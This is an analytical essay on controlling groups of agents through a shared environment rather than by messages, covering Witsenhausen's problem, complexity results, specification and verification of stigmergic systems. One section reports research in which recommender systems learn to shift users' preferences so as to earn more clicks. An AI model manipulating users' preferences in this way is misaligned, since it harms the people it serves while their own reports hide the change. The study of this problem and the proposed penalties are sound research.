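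This can mislead an engineer who improves the two controllers one at a time. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller's best reply is linear too, and vice versa. Once the controllers use one of the best linear pairs, neither can lower the cost below 0.96 by itself, but changing both together could cut it to about 0.167. Telsang and colleagues derive a pair of equations that the best rules must satisfy, and argue that the equations have only one solution. The benchmark case contradicts this, because both of the best linear pairs satisfy the equations.

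*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) reports a proof of exactly when a linear rule is the best available. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is best whatever the value of k. For larger σ, it is best only if k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. The paper's formula puts the threshold at about 1.98 when σ is 5, far above the benchmark k of 0.2. Signalling through the state therefore helps when the state varies enough and the penalty for moving it is small enough.

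Lu and Li argue that below the threshold, the best rule for the first controller is nonlinear and can't be written exactly with any finite formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, even piecewise. A simple staircase might still come very close to it. To check the threshold, they searched for better rules at 192 combinations of k and σ and found 39 improvements on the best linear rule, all below the threshold. The preprint dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine the proof.

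The benefit can be much larger than in the benchmark. Lu and Li cite a result by Mitter and Sahai that staircase rules can beat the best linear rule by any factor, given suitable values of k and σ.

However, Witsenhausen's first controller is not fully an upper agent. It acts once and never checks the result, and the same designer chooses both controllers' rules to serve one shared objective. The second controller's rule is therefore designed to interpret the levels the first one sets, whereas a manager who locks a door has no such arrangement with the worker. The problem isolates what happens when information must travel through the system being controlled, but it leaves out the added difficulty of a lower agent with its own response rule.

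### Conditions that make it easier

The information structure specifies what each agent knows each time it acts. Control theorists have found two conditions on it that remove much of the difficulty.

Ho and Chu introduced the condition of partially nested information in 1972, which requires that if one controller's action affects what another sees, the second also knows everything the first knew when it acted. The second controller can then work out the first one's action from the first one's rule, so observing the action's effects gives it no new information about what the first knew. Under this condition, the best rules are linear when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the random quantities are normal. Witsenhausen's problem meets all of these requirements except partially nested information.

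Quadratic invariance is a related condition, due to Rotkowitz and Lall (2006), in *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control*. Let the matrix G describe how the controllers' actions affect their measurements, and let K describe how each action depends on each measurement. The design allows some of these dependencies and forbids others, by setting entries of K to zero. The allowed set is quadratically invariant if, for every allowed K, the product

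K G K

is also allowed. The product follows an influence from a measurement to an action, through the system to another measurement, and on to another action. The condition says that this route must not create a dependency that the design forbids.

Take two controllers, each of which uses only its own measurement, and suppose that the first one's action affects what the second measures. Then

K = [k₁ 0; 0 k₂] and G = [0 0; g 0]

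where a semicolon separates the rows. The lower-left entry of KGK is k₂gk₁. It isn't zero, although the design requires a zero there, so the condition fails. This is the pattern in Witsenhausen's problem. If the second controller may also use the first one's measurement, the design no longer forbids that entry and the condition holds.

When the condition holds, the search for the best linear controller becomes a convex problem, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. When it fails, a search can settle on a rule that isn't the best, even if it considers only linear rules. In the benchmark, shrinking the state by 4% and shrinking it by 96% both give a loss of 0.96, but shrinking it by half gives about 1.11. A search that starts near one of the two good rules would have to go through worse ones to find the other.

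In networks where information takes time to travel, the condition holds if messages between the controllers travel at least as fast as the effects of their actions travel through the physical system. By the time an action's effects reach a controller, it has then received the information that the acting controller had.

The form of the cost function can also make the problem easier. Lu and Li describe a result by Bansal and Başar that, in a family of problems including Witsenhausen's, linear rules are best if the cost function contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. In Witsenhausen's problem, the final error, (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)², contains such a product because the first controller's move changes what the second has to correct.

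This result allows a fairer comparison than the one with the free message line in the table. Suppose the first controller sends a signal over a separate line with the same noise and the same penalty on signal strength. The signal does not change the state, and the second controller must cancel x₀ using only what it receives. The best rule is now linear, and the lowest possible cost for the benchmark values is 1.96. This is far worse than 0.167 because the second controller no longer gets a reading of the state itself. A shared medium can therefore be better or worse than a message line, and the rules that work well on it can be of a different kind.

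### The effect of free communication

Computer scientists have studied a broader version of the problem, in which several agents act repeatedly, each sees only part of the environment, and all share one reward. The task is to decide whether the agents could follow rules that earn at least a given average reward over a limited number of steps.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is complete for the class NEXP, even with only two agents. This means that it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (For a related task, designing several programs that each see part of the input, no algorithm can always tell whether a solution exists.)

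Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, analyze how communication changes the difficulty of a team's decision problem. If every agent can share all its observations instantly and without penalty, the group can act as a single agent that has all of them. The problem then drops to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the combined observations also reveal the complete state of the world, it drops to P, and the time needed grows polynomially too.

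Pooling the agents' observations lowers the complexity because a planner can then consider each possible history separately and choose the best joint action for it. Without pooling, an agent must choose the same action in every situation that looks the same to it, whatever the others have seen, so the planner has to judge whole sets of rules together. NEXP is proven to be harder than P. Most researchers expect that it is also harder than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

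These results only partly support the reply to the sceptic. Pynadath and Tambe also consider messages that carry a penalty, and with these the problem remains NEXP-complete in the general case. A message channel helps in the worst case only if agents can use it so freely that they have no reason to withhold anything. Many real channels don't meet this condition. Anthropic's orchestrator and subagents can send each other text, but they lose detail when they summarise their findings, and every token costs money.

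These are also all worst-case results, so they don't imply that a particular group of agents linked by a shared environment will be hard to design.

### Controllers linked by a beam

*Controlling Smart Matter* (Hogg and Huberman, 1996) offers an older comparison, which keeps the task fixed and changes how the controllers are linked. It studies materials with many tiny sensors, computers and actuators built into them. Its example is a chain of elements joined by springs and held at both ends, like a beam under enough load to buckle it. A controller at each element measures how far the element has moved out of line and pushes it back.

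They compared four arrangements. Under local control, each controller uses only its own measurement and affects the others only by moving the material. Under global control, every controller has access to the position of every element. In a hierarchy, "managers" pass on the average displacement of small groups of elements and then of larger groups. In a multihierarchy, every controller gets these averages for regions centred on itself.

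In the ideal case, all four arrangements need the same minimum control strength to keep the beam straight. With eight elements and the settings that Hogg and Huberman used, that minimum is 0.679. This supports the sceptic, because the messages don't stabilise any beam that physics alone would leave unstable.

However, the local controllers push harder overall. Only long, gentle bends make the beam buckle, while short ripples die out on their own. A controller that senses only its own position can't distinguish the two, so it pushes against both. If two kinds of bend are unstable, as in the example, Hogg and Huberman's formulas give a control response whose overall size is proportional to √2 under global control and to √N under local control, where N is the number of elements. With eight elements the local response is twice as large as the global one, and with 32 it is four times as large.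 The hierarchies are in between.

In Hogg and Huberman's simulation of eight elements, local control was the most sensitive to errors in the parts, apparently because its larger responses magnified them. A general argument about large random systems had led them to expect local control to tolerate errors best, because it has the fewest connections. Under global control, errors in the parts could let a small disturbance to a beam grow about 30-fold before it faded, even when the beam was stable in the long run. Local control is not prone to this, because such errors don't make its responses asymmetric.

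The comparison provides little evidence about command, because the managers give no orders and only pass on averages. Hogg and Huberman note that one can treat them as mere communication channels. The local controllers do not try to steer one another either. The study therefore compares physical links alone with physical links plus messages. Hogg and Huberman also suggest that waves in the material might carry information between controllers, which would reduce the need for wires. If so, the beam would be a message channel as well as the object being controlled.

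### How far the translations go

The sceptic is right that physical make-up does not distinguish control through a shared environment from control by messages. A modeller can describe a wire as a medium or a building as a messenger, and inspecting the parts will not show either description to be wrong.

The argument about formal properties is more evenly balanced. A translation into messages always exists if the relay may be as slow and noisy as the medium, lose as much information, and take as much effort to use. The translated system is then the same system with different labels, so no theorem about what agents can achieve will distinguish the two. But the sceptic wanted to apply what engineers know about message-passing systems, and most of that knowledge concerns channels that deliver a message without altering anything else. The formal results change when information has to pass through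 the state being controlled, as it does in Witsenhausen's problem, whether or not that state is called a messenger.

This division, however, doesn't match the one between direct command and environment-mediated control. A reliable shared store is a medium, but if Witsenhausen's controllers could use one without penalty, the first could write x₀ in it and the cost would be zero, so the store would have the same effect as a message line. The formal difference depends on what the medium can carry and how heavily changes to it are penalized, so a notice board and a locked door can fall on opposite sides of the division although both are shared environments.

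The strongest case for treating environment-mediated control as distinct is that it places different demands on the engineer. The designer of a system with free and reliable messages can often treat the group as one agent, or tune one controller after another. With a medium like Witsenhausen's, tuning the controllers separately can leave the cost function nearly six times as high as necessary, and neither controller's own results would reveal the mistake. Simulating a shared memory with messages replaces the risk that the store fails with the risk that half the machines fail. The smart-matter controllers could all keep the beam straight, but local control would require stronger actuators and more accurate parts.

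These problems do not depend on whether the lower agent obeys. Designers face them even when the agents share a goal, as Witsenhausen's controllers and the agents in the complexity results do. An upper agent that steers a worker, a microbe or a language model through a shared environment must also deal with a response rule it did not choose, and turning the environment into messages does not change that rule.

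## Specifying what the system should do

A specification states what a system must do, so that somebody can check whether it does. When an upper agent works through a shared environment, the designer can place a requirement on the medium, on the lower agents' behaviour or on the outcome. In the corridor, the designer might require that the right-hand door stays locked after five o'clock, that the workers leave by the left, and that nobody touches the wet paint on the right. A locked door doesn't guarantee that the workers turn left, since some may wait for the cleaner. Even if they all turn left, a courier coming in from the street may brush against the paint.

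### Three places for a requirement

In the example of a hundred agents and one signal, each agent acted with probability m²/(m² + 100), so holding the signal m at 20 made 80 of them act on average. The 100 in the formula is 10², and 10 is the agents' threshold, the signal strength at which half of them act. Suppose the threshold shifts to 15, perhaps because someone has updated the agents' software. The signal is still at 20, as the specification requires, but the probability of acting is now

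400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64

Only 64 agents act, instead of the 80 the designer wanted. To get 80 again, the upper agent would have to raise the signal to 30, which would break the requirement on the medium.

Now suppose that each agent that acts carries one load, and that the designer wants 80 loads to arrive at every step. If a quarter of the loads fall off on the way, 80 agents deliver only 60. Delivering 80 would take about 107 agents, which is more than the system has, so no signal could be strong enough to meet the target.

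| Situation | Signal at 20? | 80 agents act? | 80 loads arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 10, no losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold 15, same signal | Yes | No, 64 | No, 64 |
| Threshold 15, signal raised to 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold 10, a quarter of the loads lost | Yes | Yes | No, 60 |

The Tampere experiment with language models is a rough counterpart. When Abrahamsson and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano, agents wrote to the shared store in every usable run and read one another's entries in most runs, but both agents in a pair were right in fewer than a third of them.

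Under direct command, the first two requirements are nearly the same, because an obedient agent does what the message specifies. The outcome can still be wrong. For example, the inner controller of a cascade can hold the oil flow exactly at its set point while the stream is too cold.

The upper agent has most power over the medium, and the state of the medium is usually the easiest thing to check, but a signal of 20 is rarely a goal in itself. One compromise is to specify the behaviour fairly tightly, say 75 to 85 agents acting, and let the upper agent choose any signal between 0 and 40. The designer would then need a separate reason to believe that the right number of agents acting produces the right number of loads.

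### What the specification has to contain

A designer can specify direct orders to 80 agents without describing the environment between them. If control works through a signal instead, the designer has to state four things that a chain of command leaves implicit. The last column of the table assumes that the upper agent keeps adding 2 to the signal at each step and makes no corrections.

| What to state | In the signal example | If the statement is wrong |
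|---|---|---|
| Who may write to the medium | Only the upper agent adds to the signal | A third party adds 1 a step, and 90 agents act |
| How the medium changes by itself | The signal loses 10% at each step | It loses 12%, and 74 act |
| Which response rule the agents follow | Half of them act at a strength of 10 | Half act only at 15, and 64 act |
| What happens when someone replaces an agent | The new agent has the same threshold | 30 new agents have a threshold of 20, and 71 act |

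An upper agent that counts how many agents act could correct any of these errors without finding the cause. But it would still rely on one assumption about the response rule, that a stronger signal makes more agents act. If the new agents avoided strong signals, strengthening the signal to correct a shortfall would make the shortfall worse.

Paredes García's formalism can serve as a checklist, since it has separate entries for permitted actions, decay, and each agent's observation and response. The designer has to supply the list of permitted actions, because the theory doesn't derive it. The list pairs actions with states of the medium but doesn't identify agents, so a designer who wants to restrict which agents may write to the medium has to add agent identities to the list.

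Paredes García defines a class of systems for resources that only one agent should claim at a time, such as locks or reservations. Each resource has a status and an owner, and at most one agent may own a claimed resource. But the owner entry has room for only one name, so any medium with such an entry meets this condition automatically. Two agents with out-of-date copies of the entry could still both act as the owner, as could happen in Pugachev's code-writing system. The specification therefore also has to state how old an agent's copy may be when the agent acts.

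For the response rule, Paredes García calls a set of features response-sufficient if it determines whether an agent becomes active and what it then does. Signal strength is enough for simple agents with a fixed threshold. Nobody can list such features for a language model with much confidence, given that removing one sentence from the prompt almost stopped GPT-6 Astra's agents from reading one another's entries.

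Replacing one language model with another is risky. In the Tampere experiment, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents nearly always succeeded, while pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents never did. Even the same model may behave differently through another online service. GPT-5.4 did, and the one setting that differed between the services did not explain the change. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that researchers report the service, the settings and the rule their software uses to read replies. They also cite Hayler and colleagues, who found that leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Replacing one agent in a group could therefore do more damage than replacing them all with copies of the same model.

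Abrahamsson and colleagues also advise separating the state that agents share and giving each agent its own set of names for entries. Separate names would have stopped two of their agents from saving different results under the same name. Completely separate stores would also prevent interference, but an upper agent could then no longer steer other agents through the store. A designer who wants steering without interference has to specify which agents may read each entry as well as which may write it.

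### Agents composed of agents

These lists assume that the designer knows which agents to write about. That is less clear when one agent consists of others, as a company consists of departments and employees. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that the lack of a good mathematical theory of such systems is a critical gap in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs, asks for a formalism that meets three conditions:

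1. Objects at different levels are of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
2. It can describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a company that gains agency at its employees' expense.
3. The objects are agents, so the formalism represents something like their goals and beliefs.

As a working test, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if it is useful to model the group as having beliefs and goals. An ant colony would probably pass, and a crowd in a shopping centre would not.

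Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* covers what existing theories lack. Social choice theory describes how individuals' preferences combine into a group decision, but it offers no easy way to express that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets and traders describe effects in both directions between individuals and the group, but Kulveit doubts that buying and selling can represent everything people in an organisation do to one another, such as making deals outside the market. Kulveit worries that we can't clearly specify what we can't model, such as how a company that has moved most of its thinking to AI should treat people it no longer needs.

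A designer who followed Kulveit would describe the company and each employee in the same terms: what each believes, what it aims at and what it wants the other level to be like. The designer would also limit how much agency one level may take from the other. Kulveit would like the theory to be able to express "kindness" from the whole to its parts.

For now, a designer could write all this only in ordinary language. Kulveit considers this fragile, because a model trained mainly on its own understanding of a word such as "honesty" could end up far from what people mean by it.

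One reader of Kulveit's post asked whether the main question is still whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit replied that the larger agent need not be the more powerful one, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has only a little agency. Another objection was that a group of agents is a poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is said to be more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. This matters to the proposal because Kulveit expects the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to be composite in the way a mind is. A third doubt was that a single set of rules for every level may not exist, since in physics the rules that hold at a small scale can break down at a large one.

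A designer who uses a shared environment to control a company also needs to know which part of the company changes that environment, for instance a personnel department that changes the bonus scheme. A description of the company as one agent with one goal leaves this out.

The theory is unlikely to arrive soon. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time people work on the wider line of research that includes Kulveit's work.

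### Constraints that leave enough room

A designer can already specify constraints without a theory of composite agents. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of a slime mould that normally spreads in every direction but finds the shortest path when placed in a maze. The walls rule out most of what the mould could do, and its own behaviour determines which of the remaining paths it takes.

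Bennett represents each part of a system by the set of policies it could follow while doing its own job. The parts can act as a collective if these sets have at least one policy in common. Constraints from above shrink the sets, and if the constraints are too tight, the sets no longer share a policy.

For example, suppose three agents have to meet. The first is free at one, two and three o'clock, the second at two, three and four, and the third at three, four and five, so they can all meet only at three. If an upper agent locks the meeting room at three, no time suits everyone, but the first two agents can still meet at two, or the last two at four. Bennett calls such a remaining group a splinter and compares the result to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and pursue their own growth. Bennett says this is only an analogy. The proof shows that the whole group has no common policy,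 but it doesn't show that the splinters will do harm.

Bennett's main theorem, the Law of the Stack, concerns how much freedom one layer of a system leaves to the layer built on top of it. Bennett measures a layer's freedom by the number of further commitments that its policy leaves open. In simplified form, the theorem is

options above ≤ 2^(options below)

If the lower layer keeps four options open, the upper layer has at most 16. If a designer removes one of the four, the limit falls to 8.

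The theorem gives an upper bound, so relaxing a constraint doesn't guarantee any improvement. The bound also grows so quickly with the number of options in the lower layer that it hardly matters unless there are very few. With 100 options, it is about 10³⁰.

Bennett advises using the weakest constraints that still produce the behaviour the designer wants. In practice, a designer would choose some constraints, observe what the group does, tighten or relax them, and repeat. The written specification would contain the target behaviour and the constraints, with the reason the target fails without each one. Bennett accepts that deciding which constraints are necessary involves a value judgement.

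The advice to use the weakest constraints that secure the target behaviour suits a designer who wants a system to adapt. It suits a cautious designer less well, because weak constraints also leave open options the designer may not want. For example, an AI agent may sort files well with access to the whole network, and the target behaviour alone gives no reason to remove that access. The designer would have to specify what the agent must not do as well, and then look for the weakest constraints that secure both the target behaviour and these limits.

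### Incentives in place of constraints

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, relies on incentives rather than the constraints Bennett uses. In its account, signals produce alignment by turning a constraint on the whole system into something each part has its own reason to respond to.

The preprint takes the term "virtual governor" from electricity grids. A grid's frequency rises when power stations generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less. Each station adjusts its output in response to the frequency, without information about total demand. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of ten stations adds 1 megawatt for every 0.01 hertz that the frequency is below its target. If demand rises by 50 megawatts, the frequency falls by 0.05 hertz and each station adds 5 megawatts, which restores the balance. The virtual governor is the goal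 that the stations together appear to pursue, although no station contains it.

A designer using this approach would specify three things: the constraint on the whole system, a signal that changes when the system violates it, and a penalty or reward that leads each agent to reduce the violation for its own benefit. With a pollution tax, for example, the government makes emitting expensive and lets each factory decide how much to emit.

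The specification would still need assumptions about the agents. If five of the ten stations ignore the frequency, the same rise in demand lowers the frequency by 0.1 hertz, twice as much as when all ten respond. According to the preprint, agents can also defect or leave, since incentives don't oblige anyone to take part. A designer therefore has to consider what an agent could gain by ignoring the signal, and what the system does when several agents ignore it.

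The preprint calls the virtual governor a causal driver of the system, which is open to Craver and Bechtel's objection to the idea that wholes act on their own parts. The goal that emerges may also not match the goals of any person or organisation, which is a more serious problem for a designer. The preprint acknowledges this and leaves predicting a governor's values to future research. So a designer could specify every signal exactly, see the system meet that specification, and still not know what outcome the system would pursue.

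### Side effects of steering through the environment

Requirements on behaviour or outcomes avoid that problem, but they let the upper agent choose the means, some of which may be unwelcome. When the threshold rose to 15, the upper agent could get 80 agents to act by raising the signal to 30. Suppose another hundred agents read the same signal and still have a threshold of 10. The higher signal causes 90 of them to act instead of 80. A specification that covers only the first group would still be fully met.

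The upper agent might instead leave the signal at 20 and lower the threshold back to 10. This would be a sensible repair if the threshold were a software setting that somebody had changed by mistake. But if the lower agents are people, their threshold is part of what they want, and the upper agent would be changing their preferences to meet its own target.

Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a website shows, can have an incentive to do this. A recommender changes what is on the screen rather than giving users orders, and it earns a reward when they click. Like the manager in the corridor, it depends on how people respond to what they find. It is an imperfect example of environment-mediated control, because each user has a personal feed and the recommender usually maximizes clicks rather than aiming for a chosen number.

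Planning further ahead can make this worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user clicks on 50% of the varied articles a site offers and 40% of the one-sided ones. After seeing ten one-sided articles, the user comes to prefer them and clicks on 80%.

| Articles shown | Expected clicks if all are varied | Expected clicks if all are one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 7 | 7.2 |
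| 100 | 50 | 76 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks over the next ten articles does better by showing varied ones, but over the next hundred it does better by changing the user first. Nobody has to program it to manipulate people, because manipulation earns it more clicks.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested whether a learning system would discover such a strategy. Its recommender was trained on simulated users whose preferences could change, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The recommender learned to make recommendations that shifted those preferences and then benefited from the shift. This shows that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy when it exists, but not how often real recommenders use it, because the simulation was much smaller than any real website and had a known cause of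 opinion change built in. The paper also argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work here.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a penalty on changes to users' preferences that a designer could add to the specification. The designer would define a range of "safe shifts", for example those close to how preferences would have changed without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender during training for going outside it. To predict these shifts before releasing a new recommender, the designer would use records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences change. In simulated experiments, the learned model was effective at estimating preferences and how users would respond to new recommenders.

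In the signal example, the corresponding clause would let the upper agent change the signal but require the threshold to stay close to what it would have been without interference. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which alternative counts as no interference. For example, people who don't use a recommender still read something.

Lower agents can report being content even when the upper agent has changed what they want. Kulveit makes this point about cults in Filan's interview. Cult members approve of what they are doing, and judged by their current preferences, they are well aligned with the cult. The user who has come to prefer one-sided articles would also report being satisfied. To detect such a change, a designer needs a record of what people wanted before the steering began, or a comparison group that the upper agent never reached.

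## Verifying a system whose parts meet only in the environment

A specification is only useful if somebody can check that the system meets it. A proof can cover every case if its assumptions hold, not just the cases that come up when the system runs. Proofs about large systems usually depend on checking the parts separately, which is fairly easy in a chain of command.

### What a chain of command offers

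*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) shows how to design a supervisor, a program that blocks some of an agent's actions so that the agent meets a specification. The supervisor can't block certain actions, which are called uncontrollable. The goal is the maximally permissive supervisor, which leaves the agent as many options as possible.

In one example, an agent has to take an express shipment from a warehouse to a café without delay. After the first road, the agent can take road a towards the café or road c to a place where bad weather or roadworks may hold it up. The supervisor can't control the weather, but it can block road c.

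The computer first works with a simple model that contains only routes, deliveries and delays. A delay can follow route C, which consists of the first road and road c, so the supervisor has to block that route. That leaves route A, then route B, then delivery. The computer then works out how to carry out each of these in detail, without having to consider road c. Route B, for example, can use either of two parallel roads, and delivery means unloading the shipment and getting a signature.

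This can save a lot of work. If a plan has ten steps and each step can be done in three ways, a search of the detailed model has to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The two-stage method needs ten searches of three options each, plus one search of the simple model.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that both methods permit exactly the same behaviour if certain conditions hold:

1. A high-level action is possible exactly when the agent has some way to carry it out.
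2. The agent does nothing except carry out high-level actions, one at a time, without mixing the steps of two of them.
3. Each completed sequence of detailed steps belongs to only one high-level action.
4. The supervisor can enforce a choice of high-level actions exactly when it can enforce the corresponding choice of detailed steps.

The last condition fails in their example, where two high-level actions begin with the same detailed step and an uncontrollable event then determines which one the agent has performed. The supervisor can block only the first step, which rules out both actions, but the simple model represents them as actions it can block separately.

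Control theorists have studied such conditions for much longer. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) credits Zhong and Wonham with introducing the two-level approach and describes several later conditions that keep the levels consistent when the supervisor can observe every event. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2019) deals with supervisors that miss some events. It proves that a computer can check two known conditions for this case, at least in systems with finitely many states. The best supervisor found at the high level may still differ from the best one at the low level, so the paper proposes a new condition that prevents this for one important class of solutions.

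A supervisor resembles the manager who locks a door in that it blocks actions instead of giving orders. But most of the four conditions fail for an upper agent that can only change a signal. Others can write to the medium after the upper agent writes and before a lower agent reads, so the steps of different actions mix. A signal of 20 could come from the upper agent or from a third party, so the same events no longer belong to only one high-level action. The lower agents also follow their own response rules and may do things that carry out no high-level action.

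Controllability fails too. With the signal at 20, each lower agent acts with probability 0.8, and the upper agent can't stop any particular one. It can't rule out the action by waiting either, because a signal that loses 10% at each step never reaches zero. A locked door, by contrast, prevents an action as long as it stays locked.

The first condition is the easiest to keep, because a designer can still write a simple model of the group that is correct on average, for example that a signal of 20 makes about 80 agents act. But this model is correct only if everyone who writes to the medium behaves as expected.

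### A contract over a shared medium

Engineers can make that expectation part of the proof by using an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies how a component will behave as long as its surroundings meet a stated condition. The computer scientist Cliff Jones proposed a version of this idea in 1983 for programs that interfere with one another by changing shared variables.

Suppose the designer wants the average share of active agents to stay between 75% and 85%. An agent acts with probability m²/(m² + 100), so the signal m has to stay between about 17.3 and 23.8. The upper agent adds 2 at every step. If w is what everybody else adds, minus anything they remove, then

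next m = 0.9 × m + 2 + w

At the bottom of the band, the signal loses 1.73 and gains 2, so the others can remove up to 0.27 without pushing it out. At the top, it loses 2.38 and gains 2, so they can add up to 0.38. The contract is therefore as follows:

- Assumption: the signal starts between 17.3 and 23.8, and at every step w is between −0.27 and +0.38.
- Guarantee: the signal stays between 17.3 and 23.8.

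The two worst cases are enough to prove this. A signal of 17.3 with w at −0.27 becomes 0.9 × 17.3 + 2 − 0.27 = 17.3, and a signal of 23.8 with w at +0.38 becomes 0.9 × 23.8 + 2 + 0.38 = 23.8. Every other combination gives a value in between. A signal that starts anywhere in the band will therefore be in it at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step, as long as the assumption holds.

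The designer can also divide the allowance among three other groups of agents, for example by requiring each to add no more than 0.12 and remove no more than 0.08. Together they would add at most 0.36 and remove at most 0.24, which is within the limits. Someone can then check each group without knowing how the others work.

The lower agents may be among the writers, in which case the signal and the number of agents acting depend on each other. Suppose that every agent that acts adds 0.0042 to the signal, and that the agents have fixed thresholds, so the number that act doesn't vary by chance. If all 100 acted, they would add 0.42, which is too much. But while the signal is in the band, at most 85 act, and they add at most 0.357, which is little enough to keep the signal in the band. This reasoning isn't circular, because the state at one step is used only to establish the state at the next,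 and the contract specifies where the signal starts.

Now suppose that somebody who isn't on the designer's list starts adding 0.5 at every step, and that nobody else adds or removes anything.

| Steps after the start | Signal | Average share acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 20.5 | 80.8% |
| 5 | 22.0 | 82.9% |
| 13 | 23.7 | 84.9% |
| 14 | 23.9 | 85.1% |
| Long run | 25.0 | 86.2% |

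The signal leaves the band at the fourteenth step. The proof's reasoning is valid, but its assumption is false. Every component on the list has met its guarantee, so checking them again would reveal nothing.

An upper agent that can read the signal could notice this much sooner. It can calculate w by subtracting 0.9m + 2 from the next reading, and after one step w is 0.5, already over the limit. Checking the assumption this way gives the agent 13 steps' warning, while checking only whether the signal is still in the band gives it none.

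It could also use its readings to correct the signal. If it adds 20 − 0.9m at each step, or nothing if that is negative, the others can add up to 2.38 or remove up to 2.68 without pushing the signal out of the band. An unlisted addition of 0.5 would then raise the signal only to 20.5. Feedback makes the contract much more tolerant, but the designer still has to state a limit on what the others do.

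The guarantee also covers only the average share of agents that act. When that average is 80 out of 100, about one count in six will fall outside 75 to 85 by chance alone. It holds only if the signal loses 10% at each step and the agents keep their response rule. That second condition is particularly hard to justify for language-model agents.

### Exploring every possible run

One person can check this contract by hand because the medium is a single number. When agents have more complicated rules, a program called a model checker can explore every state the system can reach and test whether a stated property holds. The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, and traces that reach different agents at different times increase it further.

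*Compositional Verification of Stigmergic Collective Systems* (Di Stefano and Lang, 2023) reduces the problem by analysing agents separately before combining them. It describes them in LAbS, a language in which agents can't send each other explicit messages and instead assign values to shared variables. *Verifying temporal properties of stigmergic collective systems using CADP* (Di Stefano and Lang, 2021) describes the medium as a distributed store of which every agent has its own copy. Internally, LAbS does use messages to spread new values to an agent's neighbours, much as message-passing machines can simulate a shared memory. Each value has a time stamp, and newer values replace older ones. The designer decides which agents count as neighbours, for example all those within a certain distance.

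In one example, several nodes have to agree on a leader. The nodes are numbered from 0, and the shared variable "leader" starts at a value higher than all of their numbers. Each node has one rule, which is to replace the value of "leader" with its own number if that value is higher. Node 0 should eventually become the leader.

This isn't obvious, because the newest value replaces the others even if it isn't the lowest. Node 0 may write 0, and node 2, whose copy hasn't been updated yet, may then replace it with 2. Node 0 has to receive the 2 and write 0 again before the group can settle. A few simulated runs might not produce this sequence, but a model checker has to cover it.

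Di Stefano and Lang model each agent separately, merge states that make no difference to the property being checked, and only then combine the agents. An agent modelled alone might receive any value from the others, which for an 8-bit variable means 256 possibilities per message. To narrow this down, they first calculate which values could ever appear by applying every assignment in the program in every order and ignoring the conditions. With five nodes, "leader" can only be a whole number from 0 to 5. The calculation may include values that never occur in practice, but these are harmless because no agent sends them when the models are combined.

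The list of possible values serves the same purpose as the assumption in the contract. It is more reliable because the computer derives it from the agents' code, but like the assumption, it covers only the agents in the model.

Di Stefano and Lang compared their method with a baseline that turns the whole system into a single sequential program. Each test had a limit of three hours and 32 gibibytes of memory.

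| System | What must happen | Baseline, seconds | Agents analysed separately, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock of 3 on a 5 × 5 grid, taking turns | All end up moving in the same direction | 1,875 | 4,461 |
| The same flock, acting in any order | The same | 4,787 | 4,071 |
| 3 agents on a line of length 10, taking turns | All end up at least 2 spaces apart | 1,670 | 2,511 |
| Leader election, 5 nodes | All choose node 0 | 10 | 34 |
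| Leader election, 6 nodes | The same | 77 | 104 |
| Leader election, 7 nodes | The same | 1,901 | 374 |
| Coordinator and 2 workers | The coordinator keeps approving transactions | 9 | 67 |
| Coordinator and 3 workers | The same | 500 | 233 |

The new method is slower on small systems but slows down less as systems grow. Going from six nodes to seven made the baseline about 25 times slower and the new method 3.6 times slower. The new method also cut the memory needed for the flock whose agents don't take turns from about 31,000 mebibytes to 11,000. It took longer when the agents had to take turns, although turn-taking leaves fewer possible runs. Di Stefano and Lang explain that combining the agents freely is easier than combining them with a scheduler.

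These are still very small systems. If each additional node kept multiplying the time by 3.6, ten nodes would take nearly five hours, and verifying the hundred agents in the signal example would be infeasible. Each result also applies only to a fixed number of agents with finitely many states, so a proof for seven nodes does not cover eight. Some methods prove a property for groups of any size, but they work for a narrower class of systems and mostly address whether a group settles on the right result.

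The results also exclude runs in which the system repeats a loop forever even though it could always leave. None of the examples has an upper agent that uses the medium to hold the others at a target. The coordinator comes closest, but its workers always agree to whatever it proposes.

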